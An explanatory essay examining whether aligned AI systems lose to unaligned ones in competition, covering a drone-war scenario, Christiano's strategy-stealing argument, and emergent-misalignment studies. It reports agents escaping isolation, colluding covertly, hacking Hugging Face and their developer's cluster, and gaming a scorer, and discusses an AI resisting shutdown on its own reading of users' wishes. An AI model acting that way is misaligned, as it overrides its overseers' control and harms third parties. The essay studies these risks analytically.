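# The "paradox of alignment": do aligned AI systems lose to unaligned ones, and is the idea coherent?

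## What is the "paradox of alignment" supposed to be?

The paradox of alignment is the claim that artificial intelligence (AI) systems that keep to their makers' values lose to systems that do not, so competition pushes every side to give up those values and leaves them all worse off. Writers have made this claim about weapons, companies rushing products to market, and whole economies of AI agents, but seldom under this name. The plainest version that uses the name is a short scenario that a user of Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, posted in November 2025. It describes a drone war between the United States and China in five stages.

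At first, both countries fly drone fleets under what the poster calls aligned AI. The drones follow strict rules of engagement and ethical guidelines, and fail-safes guard against escalation and civilian deaths. In the second stage, the United States makes a breakthrough, perhaps in how its drones communicate with one another or how quickly they process data, and begins to win engagements. Its slight lead compounds. In the third stage, China sees defeat coming, decides that its ethical rules are a losing strategy, and removes them. Its new fleet is fast and ruthless, disregards civilian risk and international protocol, and briefly turns the war around. In the last stage, the Americans find that their own rules have become a liability and drop them too, and the war becomes a contest between two self-optimising systems that neither government controls.

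This scenario is a sketch, and some of its steps connect oddly. China first loses to an aligned American fleet, whose lead comes from better communications or data processing and has nothing to do with alignment. When China lifts the limits on its drones, they still fight for China. A stage later neither fleet answers to anyone, and the poster doesn't explain how that happened.

The phrase has no standard definition, and most writers who put "alignment" and "paradox" together mean something other than aligned systems losing to unaligned ones. *Against Coercion* (2026) describes a "paradox of forced alignment": if an AI system can respond to reasons and develop a character, training and filtering it into obedience is coercion, which provokes the pretence and evasion that developers fear. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) is about how post-training, the tuning that a language model gets after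 it has learned from raw text, amplifies confident falsehoods. In *When Publishing Safety Research Makes AI More Dangerous*, the paradox is that published accounts of alignment failures end up in the training data of later models, which learn from them how to deceive.

West and Aydin (2024) claim in *The AI Alignment Paradox* that aligning a model more closely with one set of values may make it easier for adversaries to turn it towards the opposite set, because a model that distinguishes good from bad more sharply is easier to flip from one to the other. This claim is about tampering with a single model, not competition between systems.

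The closest related work is probably *Responsible AI* (2026), which applies organisation theory's strict sense of "paradox" to firms that want to deploy AI both carefully and aggressively. In that sense, a paradox is a tension between two linked demands that returns however often managers settle it. On this account, too much caution forfeits competitive benefits, but recklessness also destroys value through penalties, failures and a damaged reputation. In the drone war, by contrast, China loses nothing by dropping the rules until the Americans respond.

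### Alignment, principals and competitive deployment

Safety researchers often define the alignment problem as getting an AI system to do what its user wants. Alignment in this sense concerns the system's motives, not its knowledge or morality, as Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* explains. An aligned system might try to do its task but lack the ability to succeed. It might also run a massive phishing campaign for a scammer who asked for one.

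The scammer here is what economists call a principal, somebody on whose behalf an agent acts. The agent usually knows things that the principal does not, and much of agency theory studies the problems this causes. *Getting In Contract with Large Language Models* (2025) applies the idea to AI, with the model as the agent and its designers and users as the principal. In its account, alignment fails when the model does not behave as they intended or expected. In the drone war the principal is a state, but it could also be a person or a company. An aligned system, then, is one that reliably tries to do what its principal intends and stays within the limits the principal has set.

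The paradox depends on the limits, because a fleet whose only instruction was to win for China would have nothing to give up. China imposed those limits itself, so "unaligned" is a rather awkward word for the fleet once China removes them. CNAS (2026), a defence think tank in Washington, treats a military system as misaligned when it pursues objectives other than the intended ones, and by that test the ruthless fleet is still aligned. Social Europe's *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* uses the word for systems that depart from the goals people set, violate ethical precepts or break the law, and by that broader test the fleet is plainly misaligned.

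Deployment is competitive when what a principal gets from its system depends on what rivals do with theirs. War is the obvious example. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that frames AI risks as problems in game theory, includes a civilian one. Two fictional companies, NovaMind and Chronos AI, are each about to launch a system that will run power grids, logistics and financial routing, and regulators will probably standardise on whichever system gains early adoption. If both companies delay to finish their alignment work, they ship safer systems later and split the market, which both would find acceptable. If only one delays, the other takes nearly all the business, which is the best result for the company that rushes.

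*Who will put on the brakes first?*, a September 2026 opinion column in the Financial Express, describes the same bind using real companies. If OpenAI gave its next model another six months of safety testing while Anthropic or Google carried on at full speed, OpenAI could lose its technological lead. The columnist argues that every company may prefer a more cautious industry, but none wants to be the only cautious firm.

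The companies in these examples differ from the drone fleets in that NovaMind's unfinished system would arrive sooner than the finished one, but nobody supposes it would work better.

### Earlier versions of the worry

Kokotajlo (2020) had already separated those two ways of winning and added a third in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, a post on the blog of the research group AI Impacts. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it costs no more to build and run, and date-competitive if its makers can have it ready about as soon. Contests differ in which of these they reward. He sketched three such contests but warned that he did not think they were the most likely futures.

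- In one, a single laboratory's system reaches a threshold and improves explosively, which gives its owner control over everything that follows. The date is nearly all that counts. A project whose system is twice as capable at half the price, but arrives 100 days later, loses.
- In another, the world economy speeds up over several decades and billions of AI agents come to dominate it. The most successful designs spread, and their values shape the future, so cost and performance decide.
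- In the last, powerful factions scheme against each other for most of a decade through propaganda, coalitions and "cold" warfare. The quality of a faction's AI advisers matters far more than their price.

Many people worried that in a hypercompetitive economy, efficient self-replicating systems might fill every role and spend no time on art, philosophy or leisure, until almost everything valuable only for its own sake had gone. Kokotajlo asked why this reasoning should apply only to the economy. It seems to apply to any plan that relies on aligned AI to compete with unaligned AI, since at least one unaligned system "will be willing to cut various ethical corners" and will gain an advantage by doing so.

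He did not claim that the advantage is large. If sacrificing what humans value brings only small gains, he wrote, the problem arises only in extremely intense contests over cost and performance. Long contests make the problem worse by giving competitors time to strip out human values and overtake those who kept them, but very short ones are also bad because developers need time to align a system in the first place. He tentatively hoped for contests of intermediate length.

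Military officials had raised a similar problem four years earlier, in terms of human control over weapons rather than alignment. In March 2016 Robert Work, then the US Deputy Secretary of Defense, said that the country might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are" and would then have to decide how to compete (AFP, *No plans for killer US military robots... yet*, 2016).

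That August, Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's top weapons buyer, described how a less careful adversary could gain an advantage, in remarks reported in Breaking Defense's *Should US Unleash War Robots?* (2016). He said that American forces take care not to kill civilians, and that an adversary who worries less about this can decide more quickly. He described an Israeli experiment in which a tank detected incoming fire, turned its turret and aimed at the source, then waited for a human to pull the trigger. He said automating that last step "would take nothing". He expected that others would do it and that the United States would be at a fundamental disadvantage if it did not.

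In *Ground Robotics*, a set of slides from about the same time, Scharre called the problem the "Terminator Dilemma". Autonomous weapons look like a bad idea for legal, ethical and safety reasons, but the enemy is unlikely to be as concerned. If such weapons gave the enemy a decisive advantage, could a military risk falling behind? RAND's *Killer Robots* (2016) stated the dilemma more starkly, as a choice between defeat by an enemy that embraces full autonomy and erosion of the humane principles that have guided American forces. It conceded that both fears had some merit.

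### The argument in five steps

Taken together, these versions yield an argument with five steps.

1. Cost: an aligned system is less effective in the contest than an otherwise equal unaligned one. (This is a relative of what researchers call the alignment tax.)
2. Decisiveness: the difference settles who wins.
3. Switch: the losing side prefers an unaligned system to defeat.
4. Answer: its rival then does the same.
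5. Common loss: both sides end worse off than if both had stayed aligned.

The conclusion depends on all five claims, and people who seem to agree with it often hold only some of them. Kendall asserted Cost and feared Decisiveness. He did not propose Switch, and a Pentagon spokesman later told Breaking Defense that Kendall had never suggested changing American policies or values. Work left Answer open as a possibility in his remark about the less scrupulous competitor. But according to Kendall, Work doubted Cost, at least for the near future, because he expected humans and machines together to make better decisions than machines alone. Kendall accepted that Work might be right but wondered how long that would last.

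The Army's leaders rejected Answer regardless of whether Cost is true. Patrick Murphy, the Army's undersecretary, said that rivals and terrorists lacked the Army's core values and that the Army would not compromise on them. General David Perkins was less sure that the Army faced much of a trade-off. He pointed out that an artillery shell is autonomous once it leaves the tube, and that the Army manages this with rules worked out beforehand. He said it could use the same process for weapons with more autonomy. If he was right, the Army exercises much of its restraint before a battle, and that part need not slow anyone down during the fighting.

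Common loss got the least attention in 2016. Scharre came closest to discussing it when he listed what may follow if an autonomous weapon fails: deaths among one's own troops, civilian casualties, and unintended escalation. He also noted that opposing autonomous systems may interact in ways nobody planned, and gave the 2010 Wall Street "flash crash" as one of his examples.

Kokotajlo's version is an argument from selection, whereas the drone war is an argument from choice. In the drone war, two governments that would both rather keep their rules each decide to drop them. In Kokotajlo's version, nobody has to switch, because some systems cut corners from the start, do better, and take over the economy while the aligned ones dwindle. Evidence that governments or firms keep their safeguards under pressure would therefore count against Switch and Answer, but it would do little to ease Kokotajlo's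 worry, since the firms with safeguards might shrink.

The choice version also needs a stronger claim than Cost. Cost compares systems that are equal in everything else, but the two fleets are unequal because the Americans are already ahead. Call their lead L, and let g be what a fleet gains by dropping its limits, both measured in whatever units decide engagements. China's switch puts it ahead only if g is greater than L. If the limits are only a small handicap, or if China waits until the compounding lead has grown large, China gives up its rules and still loses.

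Suppose g is large enough to put China ahead, and the Americans then drop their limits too. If the change helps them as much as it helped China, they lead again by (L + g) − g, which is L. China's lead was temporary, and it is losing by the same margin as in the second stage, but now neither side limits its drones to protect civilians. A Chinese government that foresaw this would have a reason to keep its rules, unless it expected to win while it was ahead or thought the Americans would drop theirs first.

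How much worse off everyone is depends on whether the drones still obey their governments. If both fleets kill freely but stop when ordered to, the war is worse than in the first stage, but one government can still win it. By the end of the Hacker News scenario, the drones no longer obey and neither government can win.

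## What does "unaligned" mean, and who wins when an unaligned system wins?

People might use "unaligned" both for a fleet that fights ruthlessly for China and for one that ignores Beijing's orders. It helps to name these cases separately. An unconstrained system still obeys its principal but no longer has its ethical, legal or safety limits. An uncontrolled system pursues aims that its principal does not share and cannot correct.

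The five-step argument comes out differently for each.

| Step | Unconstrained system | Uncontrolled system |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Holds if the limits slow the system or rule out something useful | The system may be stronger, but its principal can't rely on that strength |
| Decisiveness | Holds in a close contest | May hold, but the system wins and its owner doesn't |
| Switch | Holds if dropping the limits closes the gap | Fails: deploying it swaps one defeat for another |
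| Answer | Holds if the rival gains as much by switching | Fails: the rival would be giving up its own victory |
| Common loss | Does not follow: one side still wins | Follows: neither side gets what it wanted |

If a principal wins with an unconstrained system, that system is doing what its owner wants. In that case, the drone war is an example of an unscrupulous principal beating a scrupulous one.

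Common loss could still be true of unconstrained fleets, but only with a further premise about who suffers. With the limits gone on both sides, the Americans win a war that they were going to win anyway. If the drones kill civilians in both countries, the Americans and the Chinese are probably both worse off. But if the fighting takes place over a third country, most of the extra deaths may be of people neither government answers to.

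With uncontrolled systems, Common loss is easy to establish and Switch is the problem. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses this point to argue against a US race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The case for racing assumes that such a system could overwhelm the armed forces of a great power, but then it could also overwhelm the state that built it if that state lost control. *You Can't Win the AI Arms Race Without Better Alignment* (2024), an advocacy post from the Center for AI Policy, compares misaligned AI to a missile that explodes on the launch pad. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that a state with a decisive advantage might come to rule all the others, but a superintelligence that escaped might take that position itself.

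A frightened government might still risk building a superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States is about to build one and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which would lead to either Chinese dominance or loss of control. If it fears those two outcomes equally, it will build, but it will be choosing a system that it expects to control. With the same estimate for China, it would hold back if it put its own chance of losing control above 20%.

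The argument against Switch is weaker for less powerful systems. A swarm that ignores a ceasefire but keeps shooting at Americans is still of some use to China, and a government close to defeat might accept it. The common loss would also be smaller, because drones run out of fuel and an army can shoot them down. As a runaway system becomes more powerful, the common loss becomes more certain and anyone has less reason to deploy it.

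In the fourth stage of the Hacker News post *AI Drone War Example*, China's new fleet acts "to achieve its objective", which is presumably China's objective as well. In the fifth, the poster calls both fleets "unconstrained" and "operating outside human control", as if these meant the same thing. In the story, Switch and Answer follow from fleets that obey, but Common loss follows from fleets that don't. The argument equivocates by using one word in two senses, neither of which makes every step true.

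### Does removing the limits also cost control?

The argument could be repaired by adding the premise that a principal who removes a system's limits also tends to lose control of it. China would then choose an unconstrained fleet and lose control of it. The repaired argument therefore assumes that China makes a mistake or a bad gamble by overlooking or underrating this danger, because a government that saw it clearly would have little reason to switch.

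The drone story gives this premise some support, because the drones' limits include fail-safes as well as rules about civilians. If China strips out everything its engineers call "alignment", the fail-safes go too. But China could keep the fail-safes and drop only the rules about civilians. The repair works in general only if a system's scruples are hard to separate from its obedience.

The best-known evidence that different kinds of misbehavior might be linked comes from work on emergent misalignment, in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow way makes it misbehave in many others. Betley and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 after fine-tuning (further training) GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding requests. Each request was paired with an answer containing a security flaw that the user had not requested and the answer did not disclose. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues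 (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment* that the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

Most of the answers were not misaligned. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the misalignment rate was 20% on eight questions that the original team picked afterwards because the answers were interesting, and 6% on the 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance.

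Betley and colleagues also trained two sets of control models, one on secure code and the other on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), neither control produced the effect. The educational control matters more here because those models learned to write the same kind of insecure code without becoming broadly misaligned. The difference seems to lie in what the training examples imply about whoever is answering. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that corresponds to a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the ordinary model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that blocking a small set of such patterns during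 fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero.

Retraining a military's model to discuss killing with soldiers who openly ask about it looks more like the educational control than like the programmer hiding flaws in the code, so there is reason to doubt that removing a model's limits must make it disloyal.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI came closest to testing the premise directly. They used a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests, a fairly good example of an unconstrained system. It scored 7% on their misalignment test because it behaved badly in a few narrow areas, for example by suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, but it showed no general misalignment. Fine-tuning on bad advice made both this model and the ordinary GPT-4o broadly misaligned, to a similar degree.

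The result changed when they used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and receives a reward for some of them. They rewarded two versions of o3-mini, a reasoning model, for giving wrong answers. The version without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the version with it. One explanation, from *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), is that this kind of training can only strengthen behaviour that the model already produces, so safety training can protect a model by making harmful behaviour too rare to reward. The same paper found that the direction of the effect depends on the training environment, so this protection is not dependable.

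On this evidence, removing a model's limits does not make it uncontrolled, but it may make the model more susceptible to later training. A drone fleet that kept learning in combat, rewarded only for kills, would be more worrying than one whose makers removed the rules and then stopped training it.

It is also unclear how common emergent misalignment is. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, then fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, twice each. Only two very large models, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters, showed the effect both times. The models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned in other ways. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping training early avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. A careful developer might therefore get the narrow behaviour without the broad misalignment,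 though a developer rushing to avoid losing a war might not take that care.

Schreiber and Goldstein's introduction comes close to stating the missing premise. They write that a defence ministry that fine-tunes a model to refuse less could inadvertently produce one that deceives its users and sabotages systems. This is conjecture, because their experiments used insecure code and, as a check, medical data, and they did not train any model simply to refuse less.

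In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026), FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues at EdgeRunner AI, a company that makes military models, removed many of the refusals from the company's model. They tested it on 221 questions that US Army veterans had written as realistic things for a soldier to ask. The model answered 3% of them before the change and 69.5% after, with an average relative loss of about 2% on other military tasks. This is good evidence that limits can make a system less useful to its principal, and that removing many of them need not do much harm to its other skills. It provides little evidence about control, because the team measured refusals and task performance and did not check whether the model had acquired aims of its own.

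The principal may not notice if something has gone wrong. Wang and colleagues found that 200 benign examples were enough to suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code. But Dubiński and colleagues gave similar models up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The models then passed the standard tests but could still give misaligned answers when a prompt resembled the original coding data.

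They got a similar result by mixing the bad data with good data from the start. A GPT-4o trained on a mixture with 20% insecure code almost never gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but did so 22.3% of the time when asked to answer as a Python string. Even the educational control data, which had seemed harmless, made GPT-4.1 misaligned when the question contained cues from the training prompts.

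This helps the repair, because it shows how China could make the mistake. Its engineers could test the new fleet, find nothing wrong and deploy it, and the trouble would appear only in situations that resembled the training. But that trouble might not amount to loss of control, since a model that praises dictators may still follow orders. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which scores eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, found that models with nearly the same overall rate can differ a great deal in which behaviours make up that rate. The behaviours that matter for the paradox are those directed against the principal, such as deceiving it or resisting correction.

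### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 a group of AI agents acted against the wishes of their principal, OpenAI, after it had reduced their safeguards. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that, to measure the most the models could do, it had made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks and had left off the filters it uses in its public products. It meant to keep the agents isolated, but they got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

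METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent investigators to examine the records. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

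This incident fits the missing premise only in part. A developer relaxed the limits and lost control for several days, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces part of the behaviour to training. Attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems and to communicate without permission became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. The reduced safeguards at test time did not create that tendency, though they may have done a lot to let the model act on it. OpenAI later found in a test that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the software and standing instructions of the public ChatGPT product.

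That figure supports the premise, with reservations. The company measured it itself, "could fall" may describe the best case, and the ChatGPT setup includes many things besides ethical limits. A government could in principle delete the instructions that protect civilians and keep the ones that hold a system to its task.

The behaviour of the agents that stayed out of the attack is more suggestive. Some wrote that it was clearly unethical and declined to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Their scruples kept them within the task that OpenAI had given them. A developer that trained those scruples away to get a more effective hacker would also have lost a little control. These are only a handful of episodes, though, and other agents noted that the attack was probably unauthorised but carried on.

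OpenAI gained nothing from the attack. Most of the agents already had the right answers but kept going because they thought the scorer would check how they had found them. The scorer did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores. Agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. Two years earlier, the Center for AI Policy had warned that an AI system asked to hack an enemy's servers might hack its owner's instead if that was the easier way to get its reward.

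The agents were uncontrolled only temporarily. OpenAI noticed them on 19 July, began stopping the runs, and later locked away the main model and paused some training. No rival was pressing OpenAI to drop the safeguards for this test, so the incident is relevant to how limits and control are linked, but not to whether competition makes developers give up either one.

### Aligned with whom?

So far the principal has been a single party, "China" or "OpenAI". In practice an AI system may have an operator who gives it orders, a developer who trained it and a state whose laws apply to it, and they may want different things. If a drone refuses to bomb a hospital, its commander will see it as out of control, but a government that has banned such attacks will see it as working properly.

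The EdgeRunner model shows the same split between developer and operator. The company built it on an open OpenAI model that refused 97% of the veterans' questions. Those refusals may have suited OpenAI, but they meant the model didn't do what a soldier with a legitimate question wanted. EdgeRunner removed them, which brought the model closer to its operator's wishes but further from OpenAI's limits.

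Katzke and Futerman note that we may want soldiers to refuse illegal orders. They argue that a superintelligence fit for a democracy would similarly need moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions. If they are right, an unconstrained system, one without such principles, is dangerous because it obeys its operators completely.

Humanity as a whole is a harder case because it doesn't deploy AI systems or give them orders. Rendall and colleagues expect leaders to demand AI that serves their own interests rather than everyone's, and they expect states that do not put power first to lose influence to those that do. They think this could end in catastrophe even if the systems are aligned. In the unconstrained version, then, everyone can lose, including billions of people who had no say in the decision, though a government might count the same outcome as a victory.

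Even "the United States wins" leaves open who in the country would hold power. Katzke and Futerman argue that a system powerful enough to dominate other countries would give the few people who control it the same advantage over their own, making a successful coup far more likely. Control might rest with a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment.

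## Can an aligned system do whatever an unaligned one can?

Cost, the first of the five steps, is the claim that an aligned system does worse in a contest than an otherwise equal unaligned one. The simplest test is to imagine two systems that have the same intelligence, computing power and money and differ only in their values. If the aligned one still tends to lose, better engineering won't help it.

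In 2019, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a reason to think that an aligned system need not lose to an unaligned one. He imagined a world in which humans control 99% of all resources and an unaligned AI controls the other 1%, which it uses to pursue some aim of its own, such as filling the universe with paperclips. The humans could expect to end up with at least 99% of the universe's resources if, for every strategy the AI might use to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans with aligned AI had a matching strategy that gained about as much. Christiano called this condition the strategy-stealing assumption.

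The humans don't yet know what they will want in the long run, so they need flexible influence, meaning influence they can use for many different ends. This need not put them at a disadvantage, because a paperclip maximiser also has to acquire money, energy and computers before it can make many paperclips. An aligned AI can acquire the same resources in the same way for the humans.

Christiano's aligned AI would "steal" a strategy by finding it for itself, through the same kind of planning that its rival used. One reader compared the idea to a duel in which the slower gunman works out that he must shoot first to win, and dies before he can. But the aligned AI would not wait to see what its rival does and then copy it.

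### The symmetry argument

Christiano took the mathematics from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In Taylor's game, each of n players picks an action, and a fixed rule then divides a prize among them. The division can also depend on a fact about the world that nobody knows. The shares are never negative and add up to 1. The game is symmetric, so players who swap actions also swap shares, and nobody starts with an advantage.

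Suppose a coalition contains at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number greater than 1. Taylor proved that if the coalition knows how the other players choose their actions, it can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the prize on average, whatever the unknown fact is.

To prove this, let k be 100, so that the coalition has 99% of the players and its rivals have 1%. The coalition splits into 99 teams, each the same size as the rival team. Each team picks its actions by the same method as the rivals, including any randomising, and independently of the other teams. All 100 teams, counting the rivals, are then the same size and behave in the same way, so by symmetry they have the same expected share. The shares add up to 1, so the rivals' expected share is 1/100 and the coalition's is 99/100.

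The drone war is closer to the case where k is 2. If two equal sides play a symmetric game for a single indivisible prize, the theorem gives the aligned side at least an even chance of winning it.

Taylor acknowledged that the theorem requires the coalition to know its rivals' method well enough to copy it. She added that literal copying would be useless in practice, because the best way to gain resources depends on where a player is and what it already has. She suggested treating each "action" as a way of turning one's circumstances into a plan, but thought it was unclear how anyone could interpret a rival's behaviour that way. A commenter on her post pointed out that the guarantee can't be improved. In some of these games, a coalition with almost two-thirds of the players can't secure more than half the prize.

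A more basic limitation is the symmetry itself, which means that every player can do whatever any other player can, with the same result. This comes close to assuming that Cost is false. A system that refuses to bomb hospitals has fewer options than one that will bomb them, and a system whose principal wants to survive has more to protect than one that wants paperclips. So the theorem can't refute Cost, but it does show that a defender of Cost has to find a difference in values that breaks the symmetry.

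### Where the symmetry breaks

Christiano listed eleven ways the assumption could fail and thought the most important was alignment itself. If people can build smart AI but can't align it, then building a very smart AI is a good strategy for anyone who happens to share its goals and a bad one for everyone else. This is a serious problem in practice, but it concerns whether anyone can build an aligned system, so it no longer applies once there are two equally capable systems and one of them is aligned.

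The next failure comes from human fragility. A paperclip maximiser can threaten people with an engineered plague, which would not harm it, or with the destruction of the ecosystems they live on. Christiano noted that the machines would have weaknesses too, since they depend on complex infrastructure, and he did not claim to know which side was more exposed. If an aligned AI tries to do whatever its principal wants, an enemy can also attack it by changing the principal's mind. People could protect themselves by talking to almost nobody, but few would accept that.

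These weaknesses matter much more against an uncontrolled system than against an unconstrained one. If China removes the ethical limits from its drones, the fleet must still obey a government and protect a population, and both are as fragile as America's.

Threats could break the symmetry even if nobody carries them out. Suppose 99% of agents want X and 1% want Y, and the Y-agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. The majority can't copy this strategy because it would be threatening to destroy a world it mostly owns. Christiano had no strong view on how serious this problem was. Whether the threat works depends largely on whether anyone believes it. A minority that values its 1% would lose it by carrying out the threat, so the tactic best suits agents that care little about what they have or that can commit in advance to carrying it out.

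A reckless agent, one that doesn't mind whether the world survives, can also use productive but dangerous methods that a cautious agent must avoid. Christiano thought this was probably not a big problem, because it is much easier to cause extinction by trying to kill everyone than by accident. Fewer people are trying to kill everyone, but he doubted that they were rare enough to make accidents the greater danger. He may be right about extinction, but many military gambles risk less than that. A government that accepts a 2% chance of accidental escalation can let its drones fire sooner than a government that accepts none, and it might well avoid escalation.

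Christiano said less about scruples. He mentioned them under "other preferences", where his main point was that people care about more than their influence over the distant future. If the AI devotes all of its 1% share to gaining influence and humans devote only a tenth of their 99%, the AI could end up with roughly 10% of the influence. He thought this would be a one-time gain and that a majority might recover some of it, for example by taxing savers. But he also noted that someone who cared only about the future might expand more ruthlessly.

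The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave scruples more weight in *Can goodness compete?*, a talk from July 2025. He set aside what it takes to get an AI to pursue the right values, and asked whether those values could themselves be a handicap. A paperclip maximiser will lie, cheat and steal where a good agent won't. The most effective strategy might also involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny, which a good agent would count as a loss even if it won. People sometimes reply that free societies have outcompeted dictatorships. Carlsmith pointed out that this evidence covers about a hundred years and a small sample of the possible political arrangements.

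This is the failure that matters most for the drone war, because China's rules of engagement are moral limits on how it fights. One simple argument is that taking away options can't improve the best one available, so the rules either make no difference or make China worse off.

But the argument assumes that everyone else behaves the same way whatever China's rules are. If allies share more intelligence with a fleet that spares civilians, or if enemy units surrender to it more readily, having fewer options could leave China better off. Even if the assumption holds, China might lose nothing by forbidding an option such as bombing a hospital, since forbidden options are often bad ones anyway.

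Christiano concluded that the strategy-stealing assumption "isn't really true" but is close enough that researchers can mostly act as if it were, and then study how it might fail. Some readers found his list of possible failures more convincing than his conclusion, and one reviewer thought the post had shown that the assumption was mostly false.

### Does deferring to people cost too much?

Wei Dai raised a different problem in the comments on the post. Christiano wanted AI systems to be corrigible, which roughly means that they keep people informed and in control, and let people correct them. Dai saw a fundamental tension between corrigibility and winning. He argued that people make many mistakes compared with an ideal strategist, so an AI that goes along with those mistakes will do worse than one that plans directly for the long term, especially if unaligned systems are around to exploit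 the errors.

He gave the example of a person playing chess against a superhuman AI. The player may know that the AI is taking up better positions on the board, but that doesn't help him find the right moves. The only remedy is to give up control and let an AI of his own, which simply plays to win, make every decision.

Christiano replied that Dai had misunderstood which preferences the AI should follow. He meant the preferences people would have on reflection, not what they say or understand at the time. On reflection, most people would want their AI to gather whatever resources will matter, including ones whose value they can't see. If the user expects a rival's resources to be more useful than his own, the AI serves him better by doing what the rival does. It might get into a good position first and ask him later how to use it.

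This answers the chess example, but it creates a problem that came up in the same discussion. Suppose an AI acts on what its user would want after reflection, and the user reaches for the off switch. If the AI concludes that a wiser version of the user would let it keep running, it may resist. Christiano accepted that people might therefore want to enforce corrigibility in every case, even where they would not choose it on reflection. But then the aligned system would again have the disadvantage Dai described, at least for decisions where people insist on a veto.

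The Israeli tank that waited for a human to pull its trigger had the same problem on a small scale. Its crew could remove the delay by letting the tank act on its own estimate of what they would want. They would lose nothing if the estimate was good, but they would discover a bad one only after the tank had fired. The aligned system can match its rival's speed only if its principal trusts it enough to remove a human check, and how much trust it deserves is partly an engineering question. Dai's objection seems strongest while people are still unsure whether their systems are aligned.

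### Locusts

The paperclip maximiser wants resources in order to use them. Carlsmith thought the hardest case for strategy-stealing was a rival with no such purpose, one with a "locust-like" value system whose only aim is to grow and consume resources as fast as possible.

Imagine two civilisations spreading through space. Whenever they reach a new galaxy, they can burn all of it to travel 1% faster to the next one. A paperclip maximiser would refuse, because it would have nothing left to turn into paperclips, but a civilisation of "locusts", which cares only about spreading, would burn every galaxy it reached. If a little extra speed is enough to reach most galaxies first, the locusts will take most of them. Their rivals could copy the strategy only by burning the galaxies they wanted to use.

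No one could bargain with the locusts either. A human civilisation and a paperclip maximiser would both lose by racing like this, so they have a reason to agree to slow down. Carlsmith called such races negative-sum and was fairly optimistic about avoiding them. Locusts have no reason to slow down, because they want to burn galaxies.

When a questioner pressed him, Carlsmith admitted that the example was "a little cheat-sy" because he had searched all possible values for one that would win. It would be astonishing if no possible rival had an advantage over good values, and the real process that produces competitors might never produce locusts. He also doubted that agents could be ranked from least to most competitive, since a shark beats a gorilla in the water but loses to it on land.

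He did suspect a weaker pressure in the same direction. An agent that starts to value power for its own sake may gain a small edge over one that doesn't. If so, agents that are only partly locusts could do well long before full locusts appear. This resembles Kokotajlo's argument from selection, in which nobody has to decide to become worse.

Whether locusts would win also depends on whether attacking is easier than defending. One commenter on the talk thought there was about an 80% chance that defence has the advantage in space, and estimated that doing nothing about locusts would therefore lose about 20% of the future's value. If defence does have the advantage, locusts could still reach empty galaxies first, but they could not take galaxies that others already held. The same commenter worried about a race to launch the first probes, which would put anyone who stopped to think at a disadvantage.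 Carlsmith was sceptical of such confidence. He said people often told him they were sure space warfare favours the defender, and that he was not an expert on the physics himself.

*Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, an essay from January 2025, makes a similar case for defence on Earth, arguing that the damage an unaligned agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. Its example is North Korea, which might have ruled the world 200 years ago with its present weapons but is now a poor and isolated state. The essay argues that the present order can survive as long as defenders have much more intelligence, measured roughly in computing power, than attackers. The ratio needed for safety may change, because intelligence may not help both sides equally. But very large attacks tend to be disproportionately hard, so that killing a thousand people at once is much harder than killing the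 same number in many small attacks.

Others think the balance favours attack. A reader of the essay replied that technology has been raising the number of people one malicious person can kill, and that superintelligence would presumably raise it further. A commenter on Christiano's post thought that a group with as little as 0.25% of the world's resources would have a high chance of succeeding if it tried to destroy humanity, because present technology favours attack so heavily and the group could hide until it struck. None of these people offered a measurement, so the 80% and the 0.25% are both guesses. The balance could also easily differ between computer hacking, drones and pathogens.

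### Stopping a rival without copying it

Christiano ended his post by pointing out that a large majority doesn't have to match what a minority does, because it can stop the minority instead. If 1% of the world starts making plagues or threatening to blow up the planet, the other 99% can arrest them or cut off their supplies. This makes most of the eleven failures less alarming.

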